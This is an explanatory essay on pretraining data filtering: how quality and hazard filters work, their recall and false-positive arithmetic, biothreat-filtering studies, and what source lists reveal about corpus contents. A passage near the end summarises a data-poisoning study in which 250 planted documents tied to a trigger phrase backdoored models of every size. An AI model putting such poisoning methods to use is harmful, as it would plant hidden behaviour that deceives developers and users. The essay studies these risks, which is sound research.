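These are good descriptions by the standards of the field. Penedo and colleagues also explained how they chose their rules. They collected more than 50 statistics, such as the share of lines that end in punctuation, for one dataset they considered good and one they considered poor. They set cutoffs where the two differed, which gave them 16 candidate rules, then trained small models on text filtered with each rule to see which improved benchmark scores. They kept three. One removes documents in which at most 12% of lines end in punctuation,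 and it cut 10.14% of tokens in the test crawl, compared with around 30% for C4's original punctuation rule.

The shares of text that filters remove are hard to compare. Soldaini and colleagues measure one step in bytes, another in documents, another in characters and another in paragraphs, so readers can't multiply the figures to find what fraction of the crawl survived. Jin and colleagues report that deduplication removed 90.2% of their documents, against 50% for RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus, and explain that they chose a stricter method. The share removed probably also depends on how many crawls developers deduplicate together. Penedo and colleagues cut their tokens by 89%, to 4 trillion, when they deduplicated all 96 crawls together, but by 44% when they deduplicated each crawl separately.

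The share of text a filter removes also depends on which filters ran before it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested three rules from DCLM, an open web corpus. Applied alone, the rules left 28.2%, 45.3% and 50.4% of the tokens. If they had worked independently, all three together would have left about 6.4%. A fuller set that included them left 13%, so the rules must have removed much of the same text. In a pipeline, that shared text would be counted under whichever rule ran first. The overlap was much smaller in Dolma, where Soldaini and colleagues compared filters of different kinds.

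The share of text a toxicity filter removes can depend more on its cutoff than on how much of the text is abusive. Soldaini and colleagues tried two cutoffs for their classifiers on the same crawl. A cutoff of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the content, and one of 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9%. Small models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better on benchmarks, but the developers chose the looser cutoff because the stricter one would have left the corpus below its target size.

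### What quality filters prefer

In these descriptions, "quality" means resemblance to text the developers chose as a reference. Soldaini and colleagues write in a footnote that the term is misleading because the criteria are "inherently ideological". In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested this by rebuilding GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description. They trained it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from random Common Crawl text, then ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

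The filter favoured some subjects and styles. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas also scored higher, but these school and area effects were modest. A 17-point rise in the share of local adults with degrees corresponded to a one-point rise in a newspaper's average score, and all the school and area characteristics together explained only about 14% of the variation.

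Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter's scores with human judgements. The scores did not differ significantly between articles from reliable and unreliable news sites. For essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' mark did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below amateur fiction.

A quality filter is also a poor way to remove offensive text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* scored documents with the quality classifier from Google's PaLM model and with Perspective, a service that rates text for insults, threats and obscenity. Documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low ones. Books may explain this, because they had some of the best-rated text in the Pile and also the most toxic. Models trained without the low-quality documents answered questions better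 but produced toxic text more often.

Both studies are a few years old and tested classifiers for older models, but later work reaches a similar conclusion about style. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a filter that uses Wikipedia as its standard mainly keeps neutral, semi-formal, third-person American English. Some developers, including Oepen and colleagues, now label a document's register (such as story or instructions) separately from its quality. *propella-1* (2026), a system that labels documents for several properties, cites evidence that selecting by register can help or harm a model, so the type of text seems to matter independently of its quality.

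None of this work measured what quality filters do to hazardous technical text, but they probably keep a good deal of it. A clear, well-edited account of how someone made a poison is neutral and uses the third person and complete sentences. Penedo and colleagues prompted Llama 3 to focus on school-level knowledge to avoid favouring highly technical pages. Even so, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted academic papers better than one trained on FineWeb, which suggests the classifier had raised the share of academic writing.

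A filter can therefore make a subject more common in the corpus while reducing the number of documents about it. FineWeb-Edu has about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. If FineWeb had 500 pages about the unusual poison and the classifier kept 60% of them, FineWeb-Edu would have only 300, but they would make up roughly seven times as large a share of the text. Deduplication can have a similar effect, because it removes pages with many copies and leaves rare ones. For example, when Penedo and colleagues deduplicated across all crawls, the text that remained from an old crawl had more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists than the text they had removed.

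### How much unwanted text remains

The number of unwanted documents left in a corpus depends on three quantities. *N* is the number of documents before filtering, *p* is the prevalence (the share of documents that are of the unwanted kind), and *r* is the filter's recall (the share of those documents that it catches). The corpus starts with *N* × *p* unwanted documents and the filter misses a fraction 1 − *r* of them, so the number that remain is

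*N* × *p* × (1 − *r*).

If 1 in 100,000 documents in a corpus of 10 billion is hazardous, the corpus contains 100,000 hazardous documents. A filter with 95% recall would miss 5,000 of them. If even a tenth of those covered the same procedure, it would appear in 500 documents. In Gu and colleagues' tests, more than fifty documents already made a clear difference.

Developers rarely publish *p* or *r*, but they often publish the share of documents removed. That share also depends on the false-positive rate *f*, the share of harmless documents that the filter removes. The filter removes a fraction *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f* of the corpus. The table shows this fraction for the same 10 billion documents.

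| Recall | False-positive rate | Share of corpus removed | Hazardous documents remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 1.0009% | 5,000 |
| 50% | 1% | 1.0005% | 50,000 |
| 0% | 1% | 1.0000% | 100,000 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 0.1009% | 5,000 |
| 95% | 5% | 5.0009% | 5,000 |

The filter in the first row is good and the one in the third row catches nothing it was meant to catch, but the shares they remove differ by only about 0.001 percentage points. Soldaini and colleagues report some shares to two decimal places, which is unusually precise, and even then both filters would be listed as removing 1.00%. In the last two rows, the share removed follows the false-positive rate almost exactly. A developer who reported removing 5% of a corpus would seem more careful than one who reported removing 0.1%, but the same number of hazardous documents would remain in both cases.

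This happens because almost everything such a filter removes is harmless. In the first row, about one in 1,050 removed documents is hazardous, so looking at a few hundred of them would not show whether the filter worked.

The share of documents a filter removes is more informative when the targeted content is common. If 2% of documents were pornographic, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would remove about 2.9% of the corpus, while a useless filter with the same false-positive rate would remove about 1%. A reader would still need to know the prevalence and the false-positive rate to tell which filter the developer had used.

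### What a description would need to include

To let readers estimate the residual content, a description of a filter would have to give four things:

- the category of text that the filter targets, defined clearly enough for two people to sort documents in the same way
- the filter's recall on a sample of documents that people have labelled, with the size of the sample and where it came from
- the false-positive rate on ordinary documents
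- the estimated prevalence of the category before filtering, with its uncertainty

The definition matters because a filter's name can mislead. One of Dolma's two toxicity classifiers looks for "NSFW" ("not safe for work") content, but Soldaini and colleagues explain that it detects only toxic comments on sexual or obscene topics. It can therefore leave in other sexual content that readers might expect it to remove, such as pornography.

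Filter descriptions often omit recall or report it only as part of another number. Jin and colleagues write that they report the performance of their toxicity and pornography classifiers, but their descriptions of the two include no recall or false-positive rate. Penedo and colleagues give an F1 score of 82% for the FineWeb-Edu classifier. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of selected documents that belong to the category. A score of 82% could mean that both are 82%, or that recall is 70% and precision 99%. The FineWeb-Edu test also measured agreement with Llama 3's scores, so it would not reveal pages that Llama 3 had scored wrongly.

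A recall estimate depends on the size and source of the sample. If people labelled 200 hazardous documents and the filter caught 190, the measured recall would be 95%, but the true value could plausibly be between 91% and 97%. In the example above, that range corresponds to about 2,700 to 9,000 remaining documents. A developer who found the 200 documents by searching for well-known terms would overestimate how well the filter catches documents that use other words.

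False-positive rates are easier to measure, because ordinary documents are easy to find. Soldaini and colleagues tested their language filter on a collection of spoken and written English from nine countries, and it rejected no documents at their cutoff. Heuristic rules do worse, however. *propella-1* cites a 2025 study by Su and colleagues, who found that the standard rules remove 18% of high-quality tokens.

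Prevalence is hardest to estimate for rare content. After filtering their corpus, Jin and colleagues ran Perspective on 100,000 random documents from it and compared the results with samples from two other corpora. Their summary figure for toxicity, roughly the average score on a scale of 0 to 100, was 3.45, against 4.02 for RedPajama and 4.48 for RefinedWeb. That is useful evidence about abusive language in general, but an average hardly changes if a few thousand documents in a corpus of billions are extremely dangerous.

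A random sample of 100,000 documents would usually miss very rare hazardous text. If reviewers found none in the sample, the prevalence would probably be below about 3 in 100,000, which still allows for 300,000 hazardous documents in a corpus of 10 billion. If the prevalence were 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to read about 10 million documents to find the 100 or so examples needed to estimate it to within about 20%. Developers could instead have people check only the documents that a classifier flags, but the estimate would then leave out any hazardous documents the classifier missed.

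## Do filters for dangerous knowledge make a corpus's contents known?

Some developers filter out one kind of dangerous knowledge instead of filtering for general quality. They have to define the hazard, find examples of it and choose a cutoff, and they can later test whether the trained model lacks the knowledge. Their documentation should therefore be the most useful for working out what a filter missed, but the best publications report the filter's recall and not how many hazardous documents remain in the corpus.

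### A filter for biological threats

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of such filtering. Most of the team works at EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They wanted to make models with downloadable parameters safer, because a developer can't control what people do with them.

The team targeted "proxy knowledge", fairly harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones, rather than real weapons instructions. They took their definition from WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote on six topics, such as research that makes viruses more infectious. The test's makers also released 24,453 research papers on these topics, including papers they had used to write the questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology.

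The filter has two stages:

1. A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a Llama model extracted from 15,231 of the papers on the targeted topics. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the corpus.
2. A classifier, trained on about 198,000 documents, which scores the documents that the blocklist flags. It rejects a document if any part scores above a cutoff.

O'Brien and colleagues applied the filter at two strengths. The strong version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main corpus and 9.36% of a smaller, more scientific set used in the last stage of pretraining. The weak version used the classifier in that last stage and removed 4.96% of that set. Even with the classifier running on both sets, filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

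They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Random guessing would score 25% on both biology tests.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology, without seeing the options together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

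The multiple-choice row leaves out 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. On the full test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. For the second row, software checked which answer the model gave the highest probability when shown each one separately.

The filtered models also resisted learning dangerous knowledge when the team trained them on biothreat text. They withstood up to 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as models given safeguards only after pretraining, though O'Brien and colleagues note that this is still not a large amount in absolute terms. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, so a search tool could supply what the corpus had lacked. None of the safeguards, alone or together, withstood every attack.

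### How much did the filter miss?

The blocklist caught 98% of the targeted documents in a test set. Between 44% and 58% of the documents it flagged were on target, depending on the test set.

These figures are unusually useful, but the 98% mostly describes research papers and versions of them that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. The test set also included some ordinary web pages, but the team had chosen these from pages the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. Published recall was 98.02% without the web pages and 98.21% with them, as expected if the blocklist caught all 1,027 of the extra targeted documents. The test therefore does not measure how many relevant web pages the blocklist misses.

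A reader can still roughly estimate how many documents the blocklist missed. It flagged about 34.5 million documents in the main corpus. If 44% of those were on target and recall was 98%, it missed about 300,000. But more than a third of the test documents were on target, a far larger share than in a web corpus, so 44% is probably too high. When the team ran the classifier with a much higher cutoff, it removed only 0.94% of the corpus. Taking that as the share on target gives about 80,000 missed documents. Both estimates assume that the blocklist works as well on web pages as on research papers, and most of the missed documents would be ordinary science.

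O'Brien and colleagues also read samples of what the weak filter had removed from the last stage. The research papers were often relevant, but the filter had also removed an online news report about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code. The team concluded that the false-positive rate was probably high.

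One team that built a filter for dangerous knowledge published its code but withheld the removed documents as a precaution. Any developer of such a filter faces the same problem, because a record of each item it removed would also be a guide to hazardous text.

### What companies have published

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Their filter targeted text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of recognising such text, from a list of names to a large language model that followed written rules.

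Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had Claude, Anthropic's own model, write some. They used its answers to WMDP questions as harmful examples and its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions as harmless ones. The large model did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but was too expensive to run on a whole corpus. A much smaller classifier scored 0.94. When they added the large model as a second check on the small one's results, the trained model had slightly more weapons knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test.

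With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because the score fell from 8.7 to 5.8 points above random guessing. Other abilities did not drop significantly. The researchers did not publish the share of the corpus they removed or the exact size of the model. They read some of the flagged documents and found them correctly flagged, but this does not show how many dangerous documents the classifier missed.

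OpenAI has published less. According to the model card for its *gpt-oss*, a pair of models that anyone can download, the company filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", using the filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI paper about the same models, adds that the developers roughly halved several biology datasets.

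Halving a dataset leaves every common subject in it and would probably lower a model's accuracy on those subjects only a little, judging by the experiment in which invented facts were planted at different rates.

Reflection took a more general approach with *Beam*. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it filtered out NSFW content and some kinds of personal data, and left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training runs.

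In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at the public statements of several leading developers. None of the developers explained precisely what they had filtered and how, how much they had removed or how they had judged success. Stella Biderman, one of the team, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that companies avoid giving details for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks.

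### Do the results hold for larger models?

Researchers outside the largest companies can rarely train models capable enough to be dangerous, so most tests use a harmless subject instead. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu.

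One study compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases. For each filtered model, it estimated how much computing power would be needed to train an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, removing documents made training about 30 times less efficient for medicine, and removing words and phrases made it more than 7,000 times less efficient. Both figures grew with model size. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, but no worse in other subjects.

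This is encouraging evidence that filtering keeps working as models grow. But the largest model in the study was small by current standards, and medicine is a much broader subject than any particular weapon, so a filter for it has far more examples to learn from.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) are more worried about what filters miss. They mixed English and Spanish children's stories in a small experiment and treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove. Filtering quickly became less effective when even a few of the Spanish stories went undetected. The experiment is a poor guide to how much a large model would learn from a few pages about a poison, because its model had only 64 million parameters and Spanish is easy to learn from any Spanish text. But the researchers argue that larger models learn more from each example, which would make small filtering errors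 matter more.

Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier could still be effective if they lowered its cutoff to remove more text and used enough computing power. Neither study shows how many documents about a rare hazard a leading model could be trained on without learning about the hazard.

### What an outsider can conclude

The table lists the information that each team published about its filter.

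| Source | Definition of the target | Classifier errors | Amount removed | Residual estimate | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Topics of a public biology test, with example papers | 98% recall and 44–58% precision for the blocklist | 8.42% of main corpus | None | Biology scores fell, in one format to about chance |
| Chen and colleagues | Weapons text, according to written rules | F1 of 0.94 on synthetic documents | Not given | None | Score fell from 33.7% to 30.8% |
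| OpenAI | Harmful content, especially on biosecurity | Not given | Several biology datasets halved | None | Not given |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | NSFW content and personal data | Not given | Not given | None | Not given |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical text | F1 of 0.94 for documents and 0.89 for tokens | 3–50% of tokens in one experiment | None | Near chance on medical exams |

An outsider can conclude from *Deep Ignorance* that the corpus lost most of its research papers on six biological topics, and can check this by rerunning the filter on the public corpus. From Anthropic's experiment, an outsider knows that the filter removed enough weapons text to lower one model's score, but that much relevant knowledge remained. Chen and colleagues do not say whether Anthropic used the filter for any model it released.

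OpenAI's statement shows that the company filtered for material on biological weapons, but not how much of it the filter caught. The Beam report is clearer in one respect, because its developers had not yet built filters for particular harms. A user should therefore assume that any hazardous technical text in the original sources is still there, unless another filter happened to remove it.

### Overlap, labels and hazards that nobody named

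Text that could help someone cause harm is often text that doctors and researchers need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of virology papers, which may make a model better at both harmful and beneficial tasks. O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed an encyclopedia article about combining antibiotics. Chen and colleagues found that overly strict filtering mainly damaged ordinary chemistry and biology.

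Every developer has to decide where to draw a filter's boundary, and readers can't tell where it is from a phrase such as "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Shilov and colleagues tested two boundaries on Wikipedia. One filter removed only biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. A developer could describe either as a biology filter.

A vague definition can also hide other purposes. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the same methods can suppress historical events or political views. If somebody filtered a public dataset this way, developers who trained on it might never know.

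Developers can more easily define what to filter out when a model learns from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Unlike web pages, sequences in databases are usually labeled with the organism they came from, so outsiders can understand and check the exclusion.

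Filters need labelled examples of hazardous text, and specialists are expensive. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. Developers therefore rely on language models for much of the work. O'Brien and colleagues used a Llama model to choose blocklist terms and label about 75,000 web pages, and Chen and colleagues used Claude to write all of their test documents. Rathi and Radford used one model's internal signals to find medical words and another model to interpret them. As with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, the error rates partly measure agreement with a model, and a model may miss hazards that were rare in its training data.

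Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier detects text about medicine, but they want to remove text that makes a model better at medicine. GPT-2, for example, learned basic French from short quotations in the English documents OpenAI trained it on. A count of documents about a subject would leave out such fragments.

Filters also do nothing about hazards outside their category. The retired chemist's page about an unusual poison would probably pass O'Brien and colleagues' filter, which targets biology. The team trained their classifier with documents on chemistry and offensive cybersecurity as examples of text to keep. That was reasonable for their experiment, but a reader told only that the corpus "had a filter for dangerous knowledge" might expect those subjects to be missing too. Anthropic's filter does cover chemical weapons, but its published tests used questions that specialists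 had already thought to ask.

### Can tests on the model replace an estimate?

A developer might argue that the number of hazardous documents left in a corpus doesn't matter if the trained model fails a test of hazardous knowledge. This argument has considerable merit, because people can misuse only what the model has learned. A test also detects knowledge the model pieced together from scattered fragments, which a count of hazardous documents would miss.

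In both main experiments, the test questions were closely linked to the filter. O'Brien and colleagues took their blocklist terms from a collection that included the papers behind the test. Chen and colleagues used WMDP questions to test both their classifier and the trained model. Good results show that the filter removed the kind of knowledge the test covers, but they are much weaker evidence about other hazards.

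A model that scores at chance on the test may still know some of the answers. The strongly filtered model scored 24.4% on 1,076 questions when it didn't see the options together. Allowing for sampling error, it could have known the answers to nearly 30 of them. It scored 35.4% in the multiple-choice format, and O'Brien and colleagues could only speculate about how much of the difference came from clever guessing.

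Low scores can also come from a weak model. Rathi and Radford first tried training on ordinary FineWeb, and even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical tests. Someone judging the corpus by those scores might have concluded that it had little medical text, yet FineWeb must include a huge number of pages about health. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model, whose corpus still had all its weapons text, scored only 8.7 points above chance.

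Developers can also make a model ignorant of text that is in its corpus. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on biology articles so that most of the knowledge went into a small set of parameters, which they then set to zero. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, and their model was harder to retrain in medicine than one whose corpus had only been filtered. O'Brien and colleagues treated some unfiltered models after pretraining, and these scored about as low on the biology tests as the filtered ones. The two kinds of model differed only after the team trained them further.

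High scores are better evidence about a corpus than low ones. If a model can explain an obscure procedure in detail without help from the prompt or a search tool, its training data very probably included text about that procedure or something close to it. If it can't, the text may be missing or too rare for a model of that size to learn, or the model's knowledge may be suppressed.

Tests on a finished model are useful to the people who deploy it, but anyone who reuses the corpus still needs an estimate of how much dangerous material the filter left in it. A developer might train a model ten times larger on the same documents, train on them twice, or use only the most scientific tenth. Any of these choices could teach the new model something the old one missed, which tests on the old model would not detect.

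## What follows from a list of sources and their shares?

Few developers publish as much about their filters as O'Brien and colleagues did. For many corpora, outsiders have only a list of sources, perhaps with percentages. They can reason from which sources are included, which are left out, or how large a share is. How much they can infer from each depends on whether the source has fixed contents and how common the subject is.

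### Sources that a corpus includes

The strongest conclusions come from closed sources, which have a fixed list of items that anyone can look up. If a corpus contains all of such a source, as the Pile very nearly does with PubMed Central, a reader can search the source to learn what the corpus includes from it, even on rare subjects.

A dataset may not contain everything in a listed source, because the developer may have taken only part of it or removed something later. For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues took only the PubMed Central articles with open licences, excluding any licence that forbids commercial use or adaptation. A reader who took "PubMed Central" to mean everything that is free to read there would overestimate the contents. From arXiv, they took the abstract of every paper but the full text of only the openly licensed ones.

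Kandpal and colleagues also changed the Common Pile before training their models on it. They filtered it for language, text quality and toxicity, removed near-copies across all 30 sources, and planned to repeat the better sources up to six times. One paper in the Common Pile may therefore have dropped out before training while another went through the model six times. The collected and training versions are both public, so anyone can check, which is usually impossible with a private corpus.

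If the list includes only "web pages", almost nothing specific follows. The corpus will certainly cover photosynthesis and the French Revolution, but for a rare subject a reader can only estimate. Suppose Common Crawl has *k* pages on the subject and a developer's pipeline keeps each page with probability *f*. If the pipeline treats the pages independently, the chance that at least one survives is

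1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

Jin and colleagues kept 1.48% of their original documents. If each page independently has a 2% chance of being kept, the chance that at least one page on a subject survives is about 10% for five pages, 87% for 100 and over 99.9% for 500. Independence is a crude assumption, because a filter that rejects one page will probably reject similar pages. The reader would also have to guess how many pages on the subject Common Crawl holds, since its index lists addresses, not subjects. Still, a subject with several hundred pages in the archive has probably reached most large web corpora in some form.

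### Sources that a corpus leaves out

Leaving out a website removes its pages, but other sites may have copied, quoted or summarised them. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues measured how much of this text remained. They removed every document in FineWeb-Edu that came from sites that barred AI companies' crawlers as of January 2025, which cut 8% of the corpus's tokens. They then counted the documents that shared a 50-gram (a run of 50 consecutive words or tokens) with text from three websites.

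| Website | Matching documents before removal | Matching documents after removal |
|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% |

The share of documents that matched *The New York Times* fell by only a quarter. Fan and colleagues read examples and found that many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished. Medical Xpress had itself republished text from elsewhere. The Stack Exchange matches were mostly references to other websites.

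A 50-word match may be only a quotation, so these figures do not show how many whole articles remained. A long quotation could still be enough to convey a hazardous procedure.

A corpus can also contain text from a source that isn't on its list. RefinedWeb contains only web pages, but *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) names the scientific publishers BioMed Central and Springer among the corpus's largest websites. A reader who saw that the corpus had no separate collection of scientific papers might wrongly conclude that it contained no scientific papers.

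A small share of text in other languages can still be a large amount of text. *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2022) examined corpora that people generally treated as English. Even where less than 1% of the text was in other languages, which is within the error of a good language classifier, that came to hundreds of millions of tokens. Models trained on these corpora could do tasks in other languages, and they did better in languages that appeared more often in their training data. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) reports something similar for Google's PaLM, whose training data contained more than 30 million pairs of translated passages across 44 languages, although nobody had put them there to teach it translation.

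Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the corpus with and without the sites that barred crawlers. Average scores on ten general tests were 42.5% with the sites, 42.8% without them, and 42.6% when another 1,158 news publishers were also removed. On 1,000 questions about particular *New York Times* articles, accuracy fell from 28.9% to 27.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

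Medical text gave a different result when the researchers trained a model on 100 billion more tokens, after an initial 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text. Including the medical sites that barred crawlers raised its score on questions from biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a mixed set of health and science questions from 44.5% to 46.9%. Specialist text seems harder to replace from other sources than news is, at least for models of this size.

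Excluding text by date works better than excluding it by website, because a date cutoff applies to every copy, whichever site republished it. Readers need to check whether the cutoff covers every source and whether the developer fine-tuned on newer text. A cutoff also gives little information about the age of the remaining text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that the age of the documents affected a model's behaviour, and that fine-tuning reduced this effect but did not remove it.

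When a corpus leaves out files of one type, similar material may still appear in its other sources. Kandpal and colleagues kept code files in only 15 languages and formats, which don't include Fortran, an older language that scientists still use. Their models therefore probably learned little Fortran and are less likely to write it well. But the corpus also has research papers and programmers' discussions, and either could quote a Fortran program, so the missing code files don't show that a particular program is absent.

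### The arithmetic of shares

FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens. In a corpus of that size, 0.001% is 150 million tokens, or 150,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Developers usually round each source's share to far fewer decimal places, so rounding alone can hide a large amount of text.

| Shares rounded to the nearest | Largest rounding error per row | The same error in documents of 1,000 tokens |
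|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 billion tokens | 75 million |
| 0.1% | 7.5 billion tokens | 7.5 million |
| 0.01% | 750 million tokens | 750,000 |
| 0.001% | 75 million tokens | 75,000 |

If 500 documents in the corpus were about an unusual poison, they would contain about 500,000 tokens, or 0.0000033% of the total. In a table that rounds percentages to one decimal place, the rounding error can be 15,000 times as large.

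More decimal places would not solve the problem, because the rows are usually sources and the reader wants to know about a subject. The expected number of documents on a subject from one source is

*n* = *D* × *q*,

where *D* is the number of documents from the source and *q* is the fraction of them that deal with the subject. Olmo 3's developers give *D* for their scientific PDFs as 83.8 million. If one in a million of these discussed the poison, there would be 84 such papers. If one in 100,000 did, there would be 838. Measuring *D* more precisely would barely change the estimate, whereas *q* could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, and nobody publishes it for rare subjects.

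Developers can report shares by topic as well as by source. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into 24 topics, such as "Health" and "Travel", and 24 formats, such as "Tutorial" and "News Article". These categories are useful for describing a corpus broadly, but a page about the poison could reasonably fall under "Science & Technology", "Health", "History", "Crime & Law" or "Industrial", which includes chemicals.

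The labels have errors too. Wettig and colleagues trained a small classifier to imitate a much larger model's labels. On pages where the larger model was confident, the small one chose a different topic 6.5% of the time. That is accurate enough to estimate whether a tenth or a fifth of a corpus is about health, but far too imprecise for a subject that makes up a millionth of the corpus.

### The long tail of small websites

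A list of the largest websites names only a small fraction of the millions of sites in a web corpus, though it seems more specific than a table of shares because a reader can look up the names. In a cleaned sample of Common Crawl with 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues found about 18,500 website names with more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million with fewer. A list of all 18,500 would name only about one site in 800.

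The names at the top can also be unrepresentative of the rest. Wikipedia, newspapers and scientific publishers ranked high in C4, so someone who read only those names would picture a corpus of journalism and reference works. The millions of names further down would include sites such as a village chess club's website or a personal page about a lighthouse.

Even the largest sites in a corpus may supply little of its text. *What's In My Big Data?* reports that Google Patents, the most common site in C4, accounts for well under 1% of the corpus, so the 25 largest sites together must make up less than a quarter.

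C4 also shows that a ranked list can hide a lot of text. Dodge and colleagues listed the 25 top-level domains with the most text, and the US military's .mil was not among them. Because they thought to look for military sites, they counted .mil separately and found 33.9 million tokens. That is only about 0.02% of C4, but one person would need nearly 2,000 hours to read it.

A site's name may also tell a reader very little about its pages. RefinedWeb's largest sites include Blogspot, WordPress and Tumblr, where anyone can publish on any subject. The retired chemist's page about an unusual poison is on a university website, so a reader who saw only the university's name would expect lectures and research. These problems limit what a reader can learn from the domain lists and size bands in the public summaries that the European Union's AI Act requires.

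### Counts and shares

A larger corpus can have a smaller share of text on a subject and still contain more of it. Suppose 0.001% of a one-trillion-token corpus is about a subject, compared with 0.0002% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. The smaller corpus has 10 million tokens on the subject and the larger one has 30 million. If what a model learns about a subject depends on the number of documents about it and not on their share of the corpus, a reader who compared the percentages would worry about the wrong corpus.

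The best evidence that the number of documents can matter more than their share of the training data comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and others. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 planted documents the behaviour appeared at every model size, but with 100 it did not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, and the 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up only 0.00016% of its training data. The behaviour was simple, and the researchers did not test whether it would survive realistic later training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational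 Propaganda* (2026), which used models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, found that the effect of planted text was roughly the same across model sizes before fine-tuning, but that it shrank more in larger models afterwards.

Souly and colleagues' 250 documents all taught one short, unusual pattern, so a model would not necessarily learn a dangerous procedure from the same number. Web pages about a poison would vary in wording and detail, and some would be wrong. A model might need more of them, or fewer if it already knew the chemistry.

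Counts matter for ordinary facts too, as Gu and colleagues found with small models. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) linked quiz questions to the training documents that mentioned the same people, places or things. Models with up to 176 billion parameters answered a question more accurately when more such documents existed. The paper presents evidence that the relationship is causal, and estimates that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with few relevant documents.

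That estimate is from 2022 and applies to models that answer from memory, without a search tool. Either way, any protection that obscurity offers depends on the number of documents, which a table of shares does not show.

### What the mix does predict

Shares are much better evidence about a model's broad strengths and weaknesses. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models, each on a billion tokens with a different mix of topics, then fitted a program to predict test results from the mix. They repeated this with mixes of formats. For MMLU, a test of school and university exam questions in many subjects, the program predicted better results with more text on science, history and health, and more academic writing. For HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose a sensible continuation of an everyday scene, it predicted better results with more text on home and hobbies, more on fashion, and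 especially more tutorials.

They then used the predictions to choose text for models with a billion parameters. Mixing by topic and format together raised the average score on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.6%, slightly more than selecting pages with the FineWeb-Edu classifier (54.2%). The mix was designed for two of the tests, but the gains were not limited to those.

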